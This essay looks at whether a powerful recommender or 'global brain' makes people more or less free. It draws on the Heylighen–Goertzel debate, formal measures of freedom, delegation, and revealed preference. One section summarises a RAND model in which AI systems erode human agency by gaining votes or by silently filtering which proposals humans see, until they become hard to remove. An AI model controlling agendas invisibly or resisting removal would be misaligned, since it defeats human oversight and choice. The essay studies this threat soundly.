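# Does a powerful recommender make people more or less free?

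## Background: Heylighen and Goertzel on freedom and the global brain

The global brain is the collective intelligence that all people form together with the computers and networks that connect them. Its advocates expect it to solve problems for its members. Someone who does not know what to do next, for example, would consult it and get a range of suggestions, with the most promising first. Search engines, social media feeds and AI assistants already do something like this on a smaller scale. Each is a recommender, a system that selects and orders what a person sees or the advice they get. In 2011 two researchers, Francis Heylighen and Ben Goertzel, argued in an interview for H+ Magazine over whether a very powerful recommender would make people more or less free. They did not settle the question, but evidence could help resolve much of their disagreement.

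Heylighen is a cyberneticist, someone who studies how systems regulate and organise themselves. He trained as a theoretical physicist and teaches at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where his staff page, *Francis Heylighen*, lists the origin of complex and intelligent organisation as his main subject. He also helped build the website of the Principia Cybernetica Project, an attempt to give cybernetics a common foundation. The site went online in 1993, as he recalled in *Glimpsing the Global Brain* (2021), a conversation with the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson. Goertzel is an AI researcher whose OpenCog project aims to build artificial general intelligence, a machine with the breadth of human abilities. The two founded a small research circle, the Global Brain Group, in 1996.

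Heylighen sees the global brain's intelligence as spread over people and machines, with nobody in charge. Goertzel expected AI systems to dominate the network eventually, and had proposed building one to guide it. This difference matters for the argument about freedom because advice from a network without a controller can't serve a controller's purposes.

The idea of a global brain is older than the internet. Heylighen's *Conceptions of a Global Brain* traces it back to the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, who described society as an organism but found no brain in it. H. G. Wells later proposed a "world brain", a permanent encyclopaedia open to everyone, and the physicist Peter Russell coined the term "global brain" in 1982. People have worried about what the idea means for freedom for much of that time. Marxists distrusted the comparison of society to a body because rulers had used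 it to defend the existing order, and free-market thinkers thought it could be used to justify totalitarian states. More recently, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) argued in lectures at the University of Lisbon that many people are becoming nodes of a global brain made up of AI services, and that separate proprietary services may organise themselves into larger, opaque systems.

### Heylighen's case

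Goertzel raised the fear that people inside a larger mind would become its slaves. Heylighen answered over several turns of the interview, making five claims that could each be true or false independently of the others.

His central claim was that people will get "as much (or as little)" freedom as they want. Someone who would rather follow gets one clear recommendation, while someone who would rather explore gets an unlimited range of options, arranged roughly by how likely that person is to prefer them. His model was Google as it worked in 2011, before generative search began to put a written answer above or in place of the list of results. Users could scroll down as far as they liked, although he remarked that the results were already good enough for many to stop at the first. On this view, users control how much freedom they have, which assumes that the wish for more or less of it comes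 from them in the first place.

Heylighen concluded that individual freedom would grow. The global brain would offer more options than any person or organisation before it, including the option of not choosing, or of choosing with little thought by glancing at three suggestions and taking the third. He had already imagined people delegating their choices extensively. In *The Global Superorganism* (2007), he described a software agent that compares prices and then places the order, and a cab that arrives because its passenger merely thought about going home.

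He granted that a person who chooses so casually comes under unconscious influence, but only because "you didn't want to make the effort to become conscious of it". This is a strong claim, because it implies that the user could have noticed every hidden influence of the recommender and preferred not to.

Examining a suggestion is worth the effort only if the user can find the reasons behind it, so Heylighen relied on explanation. He said the global brain should keep a trace of all the information behind a suggestion, so that it could explain why it selected and ordered its suggestions as it did. The user could then weigh those reasons and reject the advice. He said this would be possible "in principle", but that most of the time people would not look so deeply because they lack the time and attention.

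Heylighen also compared the global brain with culture. People drive on one side of the road, speak the language around them and hold well over 99 per cent of their beliefs, by his rhetorical estimate, because other people did so first. They do nearly all of this unconsciously, so they cannot change it at will. He argued that culture therefore limits freedom severely, though hardly anyone notices. A global brain would at least make its suggestions openly, so users could remember that the opinions were not their own and ask for the reasons. Heylighen conceded that a faster, more interactive system would leave people less time to question it, but he was not worried for himself because he had habitually questioned assumptions since he was 14.

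These claims depend on one another more than is clear from the interview. If nobody can change unconscious influences at will, as Heylighen says of culture, then a lack of effort cannot fully explain why a recommender influences people unconsciously. His argument requires the recommender's influence to be easier to expose than culture's, and only the promised explanations make it so. Without them, trying harder may not have helped the user who "didn't want to make the effort".

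### Goertzel's replies

Goertzel responded to the point about effort. He said that nobody has the time or mental resources to become conscious of everything that influences them, however well they train their attention, and that a growing global brain will account for more and more of those influences. Heylighen could answer that a person can still examine any single suggestion. They can both be right, since a shopper may be able to find out why one product comes first but not be able to do the same for every other ranking that week. The disagreement is therefore about whether freedom requires the ability to inspect any single influence or all of them. Even under the weaker standard, the shopper has to know which ranking is worth examining.

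Goertzel also suspected that an organised, goal-directed influencer makes people less free than a fairly chaotic environment does, even if they feel just as free. Heylighen replied that culture is much less chaotic than it seems.

Goertzel also replied that the wish for freedom may itself depend on the society people grow up in. He and Heylighen had grown up before the network was prominent, and he suggested that a society more fully under its influence might produce fewer stubborn questioners. The global brain might then give more freedom to the few who want it while shaping nearly everyone else not to want it. If so, Heylighen's central claim could be true but give no comfort, because everyone would have as much freedom as they wanted, but the global brain would have shaped how much most of them wanted. Goertzel did not press this as a prediction, and he observed that the internet had also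 helped eccentrics find each other, such as people who converse in Lojban, a language built on formal logic. Heylighen never answered this worry in the interview, because Goertzel ended the same turn with a question about something else and the conversation moved on to that.

The question was about commercial secrecy. A recommender may be able to explain its ordering in principle, but Google did not want to publish its ranking formulas, and Goertzel thought that few users minded. Marketers trying to move their pages up the list would be the most eager to study such an explanation. Heylighen conceded that secrecy was a major obstacle to a true global brain. It makes self-serving manipulation hard to detect, such as when a company ranks items higher because their owners have paid, and it prevents outsiders from improving the algorithms. He pointed to Wikipedia and open-source communities as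 the better model.

The concession weakens Heylighen's argument more than he acknowledged. He had said that users' ability to examine and reject advice depends on explanation, and he now accepted that the largest existing recommenders withheld it. His argument still supports the claim that an open global brain would leave people free to examine and reject its advice, but it doesn't show that Google or Amazon did so in 2011.

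### Heylighen's other writings

Heylighen had expressed similar views before the interview. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ*, an undated set of questions and answers, he wrote that an intelligent web "only gives advice, which you can take or leave", and that people would usually be glad to take it because it would draw on far more experience than their own. He argued there, and again in 2007, that common rules can add to freedom. Drivers, for example, give up the choice of which side of the road to use, and in return they can travel quickly and safely almost anywhere. The analogy works for technical standards such as those the web relies on, but it is less helpful for rankings, because a rule to keep right doesn't favour any destination, while a ranked list puts some options above others.

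In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen also predicted that as the world became more integrated, governments, corporations and dictators would lose the ability to control society for their own purposes, and individuals would gain autonomy. He tentatively estimated that most of the developments he forecast would take place within ten to twenty years, a period that ends in 2027.

Later texts are still hopeful but list more dangers. The abstract of Heylighen's *Return to Eden?* (2013) promises a near-utopia in which the global brain helps people develop their abilities fully. The hazards it lists on the way there include "psychological parasites" that make people lose touch with reality, and the loss of human abilities through a passive lifestyle. The second is close to Goertzel's worry about what kind of people the system would form. Heylighen's 2017 introduction to a journal issue, *The Global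 Brain as a Model of the Future Information Society*, sets out the aim of a society that empowers diversity.

A year later he co-wrote *The Human Takeover* (Lenartowicz, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2018), a much darker account of the present. It described the existing social, economic and political system as a control mechanism that steers people's will and automates their thinking, and expressed the hope that AI could help people get free of it. This is a harsher form of Heylighen's old comparison with culture. *Collective Consciousness Supported by the Web* (Beigi and Heylighen, 2021) then warned that ideas circulating online may settle into a pattern too rigid to take in new information. These papers suggest that Heylighen came to give more weight to ways in which a network could narrow what its members think, though they don't retract the 2011 claim.

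### How a recommender builds a list

Heylighen described options ordered by what a person is likely to prefer. Actual recommenders use a longer process to order them. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) reconstructed that process in *How Platform Recommenders Work* from company posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents, because the platforms treated their algorithms as proprietary.

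The process starts with everything that the platform could show. Automated moderation filters first remove items that break the law or the platform's policies, usually the same items for all users. Candidate generation then uses a quick, rough model to cut what may be millions of items to about 500 that could plausibly interest the user. Google says this step reduces billions of videos on YouTube to hundreds or thousands. In the ranking step, larger models predict how the user would react to each candidate, a formula turns the predictions into a single score, and the system sorts the candidates by score. Re-ranking then adjusts the list as a whole, because a list of individually high-scoring items can be monotonous. Instagram's Explore page, for example, penalizes successive posts from the same account. The user sees the top of the adjusted list.

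The score is where preference enters. The philosopher Étienne Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces a simplified formula from Thorburn and his co-authors, and the part of it that covers likes, comments and shares reads:

score = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share)

Here P(like) is the predicted probability that the user will like the post, and so on. Take two invented posts:

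| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | P(share) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.36 |
| Y | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.08 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.68 |

Y comes first even though the user is two and a half times as likely to like X. If all three weights were 1, X would lead with a score of 0.23 to Y's 0.21. More generally, if a like counts 1, a comment counts c and a share counts s, Y leads whenever 4c + s is greater than 6. Changing only the weights can therefore change the order for the same user and posts, and someone at the company chooses either the weights or the goal for which an algorithm tunes them.

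Real formulas have more terms. Brown's fuller version adds 4 times the expected viewing time and subtracts penalties for probable fake accounts, low-quality news and clickbait. If the clickbait penalty has a weight of 10, a 4 per cent probability of clickbait would lower Y's score to 0.28, below X's. As Thorburn and colleagues stress, no real platform optimises for engagement alone.

This complicates two of Heylighen's premises. The first is that the order follows the user's preferences. The formula has to weigh likes, comments and shares against one another, and none of these is the same as being glad afterwards. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) describes the result as the items "most advantageous to a platform's goals". Those goals may overlap a good deal with what users want, since a platform that bores people loses them, but the overlap has to be shown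 in each case.

The other premise is that the range of options is unlimited. A person's option set is everything they could choose, whatever order a system presents it in. A feed draws on a tiny part of that set. Most items drop out before ranking begins, so someone who scrolled through all 500 candidates would still not see them. Users can still reach many of these items through a search or a direct link if they know what to look for, so a narrow list need not mean a narrow option set.

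### Bounded rationality, negative freedom, autonomy and domination

Heylighen used the term bounded rationality in the interview without explaining it. It comes from the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon, who in the 1950s objected to economic models in which people compare every option and pick the best. Real people have limited time, attention and computing power, so they look at options only until they find one that is good enough, and never examine most of them. Principia Cybernetica Web makes the same point about attention and offers a guess that a brain can attend to at most a few dozen messages a day. The order of a list therefore matters, because people may look only at the options near the top.

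The word "freedom" had several meanings in the conversation. Negative freedom, which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin distinguished from other kinds in a 1958 lecture, is the absence of interference by others with what a person could otherwise do. A locked door reduces it. Heylighen's argument is strongest here, since a recommender that adds suggestions and blocks nothing leaves negative freedom unchanged, just as good advice does. Moderation is a harder case, at least for people who wanted the removed items.

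Autonomy means governing oneself by desires and reasons that are one's own. Brown draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished ordinary desires from second-order desires, or desires about which desires to have or act on. Brown's example is a lawyer who took up law to please her parents. She wants to keep practising enough to turn up every day, but she does not endorse that desire and would rather be a painter. Nobody interferes with her, so her negative freedom is intact, but she is not fully autonomous. By the same reasoning, a feed could serve a person's impulses perfectly while working against their wish to spend less time on their phone.

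Domination means being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not the other uses it. The philosopher Philip Pettit made it central to his account of freedom. The standard example is a slave with a kind master, who may live undisturbed for years but is still unfree. Applied to recommenders, the idea shifts attention from the list to whoever can change it. A company might rank everything to its users' benefit and still hold power over them if it could change the weights and nobody could detect or contest the change. Secrecy is therefore close to central for domination, though it is a side issue for negative freedom.

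### Which evidence can test which claim

Given a precise measure of freedom, formal theory can test the claim that a longer, ranked list of options, plus the option not to choose, makes a person freer. It can also show whether "as much freedom as you want" still means anything once the system influences what you want. It cannot establish how closely real users and platforms match its assumptions.

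Goertzel suspects that people might feel just as free while being less free. This is a claim about what freedom is, so no questionnaire about feelings could confirm or refute it. Thought experiments are the natural way to examine it, because we can hold the feeling fixed and vary everything else. Experiments on how people judge influence can also show whether they ordinarily judge an organised influencer differently from a chaotic environment, though a widespread judgment may be mistaken.

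The claim about effort is the most testable. Experimenters can shuffle a list at random and measure the position effect, which is how much an option's place in the list alone changes how often people choose it. They can warn some participants about the effect, or explain the ordering, and see whether it goes away. If it persists among people who know about it and are trying to resist, unwillingness to make an effort cannot be the full explanation. Laboratory tasks are short and often have low stakes, so they provide little evidence about habits that build up over years.

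Researchers can investigate whether people hand over choices and take them back when they want to through studies of delegation and field studies of search engines and feeds. Field studies observe real platforms at full scale, but they usually measure clicks and viewing time, and a click does not show whether the person endorsed the desire behind it. Secrecy has to be studied differently, by examining what companies disclose and what outsiders can verify.

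Heylighen's comparison with culture is hard to test because there is no control group of people who grew up without a culture. Goertzel's worry about formation is even harder to test, because it concerns people whose wants have developed under a powerful recommender since childhood. A six-week experiment on adults who already know what they like can detect at most the beginning of such a change.

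## Theory: does a longer ranked list make a person freer?

In arguing for the global brain, Heylighen claims that people will have more options and that the likeliest ones will come first. Economists have studied the first claim closely because they wanted to judge people's opportunities as well as their outcomes. Their measures of freedom compare sets of options, so they don't account for the order of the options.

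### Why three simple axioms lead to counting

In 1990 the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu published *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, which proposed three axioms for deciding when one option set gives more freedom than another. Write A ≿ B if set A gives at least as much freedom as set B, A ≻ B if it gives more, and A ~ B if the two give the same amount. In the notation of Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, the axioms are:

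- Indifference between no-choice situations: a person with only one option has the same freedom whatever that option is. {x} ~ {y}.
- Strict monotonicity: two different options give more freedom than one of them alone. {x, y} ≻ {x}.
- Independence: adding the same new option z to both sets, or taking it away again, doesn't affect how they compare. A ≿ B if and only if A ∪ {z} ≿ B ∪ {z}.

Pattanaik and Xu also assumed that comparisons are transitive, so that if A gives at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A gives at least as much as C. They proved that only one ranking satisfies all their assumptions, the one in which A gives at least as much freedom as B exactly when A contains at least as many options.

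Four hotels, a, b, c and d, show why. Any single hotel gives as much freedom as any other, so {a} ~ {c}, and adding b to both sides gives {a, b} ~ {b, c}. Also, {b} ~ {d}, and adding c to both sides gives {b, c} ~ {c, d}. By transitivity, {a, b} ~ {c, d}. Swapping hotels one at a time in the same way shows that any two sets of the same size give equal freedom. Larger sets give more freedom because {a, b} ≻ {a}, and adding c to both sides gives {a, b, c} ≻ {a, c}. Since {a, c} gives as much freedom as any other pair, any three hotels give more freedom than any two, and the same argument applies to every larger size.

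If the axioms are right, Heylighen is right that more suggestions give more freedom. A recommender with a thousand suggestions gives more freedom than a friend with three, however good the friend's suggestions are. The axioms don't support the other half of Heylighen's claim, that putting the suggestions in a helpful order also adds freedom, because they compare sets, and sets have no order.

Pattanaik and Xu thought that counting was naive and took their theorem as a reason to reconsider the axioms. The economist James Foster traced the result mainly to one axiom, indifference between no-choice situations. In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (2010), he weakened strict monotonicity so that an extra option need only not reduce freedom, and weakened independence so that it applies only when options are added. Together with these weaker axioms, indifference between no-choice situations still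 ruled out every rule except counting options up to some cap. With a cap of ten, an eleventh option adds no freedom. That might suit someone who never looks past ten search results, but the rule would still treat every set of ten as equally free.

### Near-duplicates and worthless options

The standard objection is that the axioms count near-duplicates as if they were distinct options. They imply that a train alone gives as much freedom as a blue car alone, and that adding a red car to each leaves them equal. Yet someone who can choose between a train and a red car seems to have more freedom than someone who can choose only between a blue car and a red one. By the same reasoning as the axioms, a shop that listed every phone case in a second shade of grey would double its customers' freedom.

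Pattanaik and Xu proposed a remedy in 2000, which Ryan summarises. They start with a judgment of which options are similar, sort the menu into the fewest groups whose members are all similar to one another, and count the groups. The two cars then count as one option and the train as another. This works as long as people agree about which options are similar, but two recordings of the same symphony are nearly identical to most listeners and entirely different to a conductor.

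Worthless options are a problem for strict monotonicity, which implies that adding a terrible hospital to a menu of two good ones makes a patient freer. Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025), in *Freedom counts*, surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries about such cases. Participants compared the insurance plans of two otherwise identical men. Each plan covered one to three hospitals, with percentage ratings for staff and comfort. For each pair of plans, participants judged who had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and who had the better plan overall.

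In one comparison, the shorter menu had two hospitals with ratings between about 70 and 90 per cent, and the longer menu added a third rated 20 per cent for staff and 30 per cent for comfort. About 55 per cent of participants thought the longer menu gave more freedom, but only 25 per cent thought it made a better plan, while 28 per cent preferred the shorter one. In another comparison, one man had three mediocre hospitals and the other had a single excellent one. Of the participants, 68.5 per cent thought the man with three had more freedom, and 72.5 per cent thought the man with one had the better plan.

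Across all 15 comparisons, Ferreira and colleagues classified 38 per cent of participants as judging freedom by counting options, and 68 per cent as following some rule based mainly on size. Many people therefore use "freedom of choice" in roughly the theorem's sense. Participants were less sure about the axiom that Foster identified as crucial. When two men each had only one hospital, and one hospital was clearly better, 55 per cent said the men were equally free and 42 per cent said the man with the better hospital was freer.

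The survey gives Heylighen some support, since 85 per cent of participants at least once preferred the plan they considered freer even though its best hospital was no better. But they were judging short menus for other people, and someone who values a second or third hospital may not value a ten-thousandth search result.

Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher, argued that a measure of freedom must account for what people value. Foster illustrates this with an example based on Sen's work, in which one menu contains a great, a terrific and a wonderful option and the other contains a bad, an awful and a dismal one. If we measure freedom by counting options, the two menus are equal. Under a rule that Sen proposed in 1991, menu A gives at least as much freedom as menu B if we can pair each option in B with a different option in A that the person likes at least as much. By this rule, the first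 menu gives more freedom than the second.

Sen's rule can't compare every pair of menus. For example, it can't rank a menu with one wonderful hotel against a menu with three bad ones. Foster calculates that when a person ranks five options with no ties, the rule can't compare about 15 per cent of pairs of menus. The rule also doesn't fully deal with worthless options, because it still counts adding a dismal hotel to a good menu as a gain in freedom.

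Foster's own measure, effective freedom, avoids this. It starts from all the preferences a person might have when the time comes to choose. Menu A gives at least as much effective freedom as menu B if, under each of those preferences, the best option in A is at least as good as the best in B. A dismal hotel adds nothing if the person would never prefer it. Foster's example is Kamala, a film lover who wants to watch dancing on some nights and fighting on others. A menu with the best dance film and the best fight film gives her more effective freedom than any menu of two compromises.

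On this measure, if a recommender could predict with certainty that Kamala wanted dancing tonight, a menu with only the best dance film would give her as much effective freedom as the whole catalogue. Longer lists help to the extent that her wants remain uncertain, so the better a recommender predicts what people want, the less they gain from being able to scroll down.

### The same options in a different order

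Sen distinguished the opportunity aspect of freedom, or what a person can achieve, from its process aspect, or how the choice comes about. The measures so far deal with opportunity. A list's order affects the process, and a simple model based on Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality shows how much.

Suppose a reader goes down a list and takes the first acceptable item. Each item is acceptable with probability 0.3, whatever its position and whatever the other items are like. The reader takes the first item 30 per cent of the time. To take the second, the reader has to reject the first and accept the second, which happens 0.7 × 0.3 = 21 per cent of the time. In general:

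P(the reader takes the item at rank k) = 0.7^(k−1) × 0.3

The chance that the reader chooses the tenth item is 0.7^9 × 0.3, or about 1.2 per cent. Moving that item to first place makes the reader about 25 times as likely to choose it, although the option set is the same. The two lists score the same on counting, Sen's rule and effective freedom.

On one reading, a good order makes people freer. If only one item in fifty in a catalogue would suit a reader who has time to look at five, a random order gives the reader about a 10 per cent chance of finding something suitable. A recommender that fills the first five places with items that each have a 30 per cent chance of being suitable raises that chance to 83 per cent. The suitable items were already in the catalogue, but a reader with limited time could rarely reach them. Heylighen's claim is persuasive for this reader and for most people who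 have needed a search engine.

On the other reading, whoever orders the list gains power over what the reader chooses. In the original model, the reader finds something acceptable among the first ten items 97 per cent of the time, however the list is ordered. Someone who rearranges the items can therefore redirect a large share of choices without leaving any reader less satisfied. This power is limited because the reader never takes an unacceptable item. But two mortgages acceptable to the same borrower can differ by thousands of pounds, and two news sites acceptable to the same reader can favour different candidates.

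Both readings can be true of the same list. Both depend on people stopping their search early, so a recommender can't provide the benefit described in the first without giving someone the power described in the second. For someone who cares about domination, it matters whether anyone can check that power. A reader who can sort the list differently, or compare it with a competing recommender's, keeps more control than one who can only scroll.

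The size of the effect depends heavily on how easily the reader is satisfied:

| Chance that an item is acceptable | Reader takes first item | Reader takes tenth item | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 3.9% | 2.6 |
| 30% | 30% | 1.2% | 25 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.016% | about 3,800 |

The person who orders the list has little power over a fussy reader and a great deal over an easy-going one. Heylighen expected people to go as far down the list as they wanted, and the model allows that. It also implies that the choices of people who least want to choose are the easiest to redirect.

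Some real readers compare several items before choosing, which weakens the position effect, and others trust whatever comes first, which strengthens it, so the model can't predict the effect's real size.

### The freedom not to choose

Heylighen counted "the option of not having to choose" among the freedoms that a global brain would provide. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin's 1982 essay "Is More Choice Better than Less?" supports him, arguing that more choice often isn't better. Choosing takes time, effort and information. It also makes people responsible for the outcome and exposes them to pressure and blame that they would escape if they had no say. Parents who can test for a genetic condition during pregnancy, for instance, may have to justify themselves whatever they decide.

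Dworkin's argument shows that a person can reasonably want fewer choices, but not that having someone else choose is a form of freedom. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein came closer to this in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015). He pointed out that some people have considered whether to make a decision themselves and would rather leave it to a doctor, an employer's default pension plan or an algorithm. Making them decide anyway, for their own good, overrides a choice they have already made, so insisting that people choose can be paternalistic.

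Counting options is a poor way to measure the freedom to delegate a choice. Suppose a hotel site adds a "choose for me" button. If we count outcomes, the button adds nothing, because it picks a hotel already on the list. If we count actions, it adds as much as one more hotel would. Neither count includes the evening of reading reviews that the button saves a tired traveller.

Delegation also changes the value of the other options on the menu. Foster notes that the usual case for larger menus assumes that people pick for themselves. If a mortal enemy picks instead, each extra option either makes no difference or does harm, because the enemy will choose the worst one. If the choice is random, adding a below-average option lowers the expected result. So when someone delegates, a long list is good for them only if the delegate is competent and reasonably loyal.

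The argument that delegation is an exercise of freedom depends partly on people knowing what they are handing over. A traveller who asks an assistant for the best hotel, unaware that it will consider only hotels that pay a commission, has not agreed to that restriction. The traveller doesn't need to know in detail how the ranking works, just as patients don't need to know pharmacology, but does need to know what interests influence it.

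The delegation also has to be reasonably easy to revoke. An assistant with an off switch may still be hard to leave if it holds years of records that a rival assistant can't read, or if the user has forgotten how to do the task. Revocability is therefore a matter of degree, and it can decline over time even if nobody changes the terms.

Finally, nobody should have steered the person into delegating. Suppose a travel site makes its manual search slow and confusing, then offers to book everything automatically. Customers may gladly accept, but partly because the site has made choosing for themselves unpleasant. Whoever arranges the page can also put the offer to delegate first, as they can with any other option.

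Heylighen told H+ Magazine that the limits on a person's freedom would depend on "how much you are willing to let it make decisions for you". That is a good answer to the complaint that people always lose freedom by delegating decisions, because they may delegate willingly. The answer is weaker when the recommender has hidden its interests, made leaving harder or encouraged people to be willing.

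### Agenda control in the RAND model

Even if each delegation meets these conditions, many of them together may leave people with less control than anyone intended. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) study this problem for groups in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. Alvin Moon is a mathematician and Benjamin Boudreaux a policy researcher at RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn members' preferences into decisions.

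The central idea is the decisive coalition, a group that can settle a decision if its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would make it no longer decisive. In a five-person committee that votes by majority, the minimal decisive coalitions are the ten possible groups of three.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. They also describe three ways AI can reduce human agency, and the committee can illustrate each.

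Disenfranchisement means that fewer humans take part in decisions. If the committee automates away two of its five seats, the minimal coalition shrinks from three people to two, because any two of the remaining members can settle a vote.

AI enfranchisement means that AI systems gain decision-making power themselves. Suppose the committee keeps five seats but gives two of them to AI systems. A majority still takes three votes and there are still ten minimal coalitions, but only one of them is now entirely human. In three others, the two AI systems need just one human to agree with them.

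In agenda control, all five members are human again and the voting is unchanged, but an AI system reads twenty proposals and sends the members only two. Any three members can still decide between those two, so counting the votes would not reveal a problem. But no group of members can adopt any of the other eighteen, and they may not know those proposals exist. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the research, Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three routes because it would be practically invisible.

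Social choice theorists have long known that whoever sets the agenda can control the result even when every proposal gets a vote. Suppose Ann prefers P to Q to R, Bo prefers Q to R to P, and Cy prefers R to P to Q. The group then prefers P to Q, Q to R, and R to P, each by two votes to one. If they vote on P against Q first, P wins and then loses to R. If they start with Q against R, Q wins and then loses to P. The proposal that enters last always wins, so the person who sets the order can choose the winner without casting a vote.

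The RAND model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Under this definition, the coalition could consist entirely of humans, such as a small ruling council. The end state becomes a loss of human agency when AI systems make up the coalition, so the composition metric has to be used alongside the other two.

The definition also doesn't show that the end state would be permanent. Boudreaux gives practical reasons to expect that it would be: AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing systems from so many institutions would be expensive. To spot the trend in time, he suggests tracking how often humans override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision each system handles. These are plausible warning signs, though a low override rate could mean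 either that people have stopped checking or that the advice is good.

### From a committee to one person

The RAND model is about collective decisions, and part of it makes no sense for someone choosing a film alone. In the model's terms, a person who decides everything in their own life is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux fear a society ending up with one such coalition, but for an individual this is close to the ideal of running one's own life.

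The voting trick depends on Ann, Bo and Cy disagreeing, so it doesn't apply to an individual either. One person with consistent preferences who compares P, Q and R in pairs will end up with their favourite in any order. The order of a list still affects an individual because most people stop before they have compared everything.

The simpler form of agenda control does apply to recommenders. When a recommender reduces a catalogue of millions to 500 candidates, the user is in the position of the committee that sees two proposals out of twenty. The concern about accumulation applies too, since a person can sensibly delegate one task after another and later find that they no longer know how to manage without delegating. Boudreaux says that AI has increased his agency in many ways, for example by letting him build software. He also writes down his ideas before he consults a model, because he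 expects to accept whatever it gives him.

*Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) connects groups and individuals more formally. It defines a person's menu as the set of outcomes that the person could bring about by having, and reporting, different preferences while everyone else's stay fixed. For someone choosing alone, the menu is just the option set. For a voter on a yes-or-no question, the menu contains both answers if that vote is decisive and only one if it isn't. The paper uses "freedom" for people's influence over outcomes that matter to themselves and "power" for their influence over outcomes that matter to others.

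In these terms, a filter that removes items makes the user's menu smaller, and the person who sets the filter has power over the user. Reordering is harder to capture because it changes the probabilities but not the menu. The reader in the stopping model could still end up with the tenth item if their tastes ruled out the first nine. Basteck and Lojkine also consider only mechanisms that give people the best outcome on their menu, whereas someone who takes the first acceptable item may miss the best one.

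A person can be well served in a single case without being free, like the slave with a kind master. But under mild assumptions, Basteck and Lojkine prove that one mechanism serves a person at least as well as another under all possible preferences only if it also gives that person at least as large a menu in every situation. A feed could please its users today by luck, or because their tastes happen to suit its owner. To serve them just as well whatever they came to want, it would have to let their wants determine what they get. The proof takes those wants as given, so it doesn't cover a recommender that can also change them.

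## Theory: do people choose what they want when the system shapes their wants?

To judge whether a recommender gives people what they want, we first have to know what they want. Economists usually infer this from choices, an approach called revealed preference. If a shopper buys tea when coffee costs the same, she reveals that she prefers tea, and if her choices are consistent, an observer can work out her whole ranking from them. The formulas that rank feeds also rely on this approach, since they treat watching, sharing and commenting as signs of what users want. Heylighen's promise that people will get as much freedom as they want also depends on revealed preference, or on some other way of telling how much freedom they want.

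### The argument from choice

Nobody forces people to open a video app, and they can close it whenever they like. Those who keep using it know their own circumstances better than any critic does. A critic who says they don't really want to watch claims to know their minds better than they do. A policy based on that claim would be paternalistic, because it would override their choices for their own good. Earlier critics made much the same claim about novels and television.

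This argument's weak point is its assumption that choices are consistent. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite a classic experiment in which people liked a medical treatment better when experimenters described its results as survival rates rather than death rates, although the odds were identical. If wording can reverse a choice, choices can't all reveal one stable set of preferences.

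The economist Robert Sugden defends choice without assuming that people have stable preferences. *The opportunity criterion* (2004) proposes judging an economy by the opportunities it gives people, whether or not their preferences are coherent. The test is whether each person can satisfy whatever preference they want to act on when the time comes. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden describes the person as a continuing agent who regards all their future preferences as their own, including ones they can't predict or wouldn't now choose. On this view, someone who wants to watch clips at midnight and have a clear head at breakfast is one person with two wants, and a wider range of options serves her whichever she acts on.

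In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden compares this to choosing a pension. A 30-year-old can see that a larger pension would be better without knowing whether she will spend it on a cruise, care or finding homes for stray dogs.

Sugden also disputes the idea that people have truer preferences hidden beneath their mistakes. Economists who want to correct people's errors, he argues, imagine an "inner rational agent" inside each person, wrapped in an error-prone psychological shell, but have never explained how this agent reasons. In one experiment he discusses, the same investment was described either by its final payout or by its rate of return. When people who misunderstood compound interest valued the two differently, the experimenters treated the valuation based on the payout as correct. Sugden replies that the two descriptions are like two languages, and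 neither is more correct than the other. Similarly, there may be no deeper fact about whether the midnight viewer or the breakfast one has the right opinion of the clips.

Christian Schubert objected to Sugden's criterion, arguing that people sometimes want to restrict their own future choices. Sugden accepted that some do, for example to guard against impulses to consume addictive products, and that his criterion may need amending for such cases. But he thought these cases exceptional, and he noted that businesses in a competitive market will sell people ways to escape self-imposed limits as readily as they sell the limits. Drawing on a psychological theory of motivation, *Taking psychology seriously* calls the criterion a step in the right direction but insufficient.

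Sugden makes a strong argument against rationing feeds, and an equally strong one for letting users choose how a feed orders its items. His argument is a weaker defence of existing feeds. He compares the consumer to a sovereign who "expresses her will", which producers then compete to carry out. But most users of a feed never state what they want, so the company has to guess from their behaviour.

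### What watching a video reveals

In the 1970s Amartya Sen argued that behaviour is poor evidence of what people want. Brown illustrates the point with a smoker lighting a cigarette. An observer can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a well-earned reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack.

Brown gives the example of a user who scrolls past one video and then stops at another for twelve seconds. She may have enjoyed it and want more like it, found it eye-catching but a waste of time, or watched it because she hated it. She may also not have watched it at all because her spouse was talking to her. A system that records only the twelve seconds will respond the same way in every case. Brown adds that such behaviour hardly counts as a decision, which makes it a weak basis for an argument about respecting people's decisions.

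A platform with thousands of observations of each user can discount the talkative spouse's interruptions, because they won't fall on the same kind of video every time. But those observations will still mislead it about a user who is reliably drawn to videos she would rather not be drawn to. Her behaviour conflicts with her second-order desire in the same direction every evening, so more data of the same kind will only reinforce the platform's mistake about what she wants.

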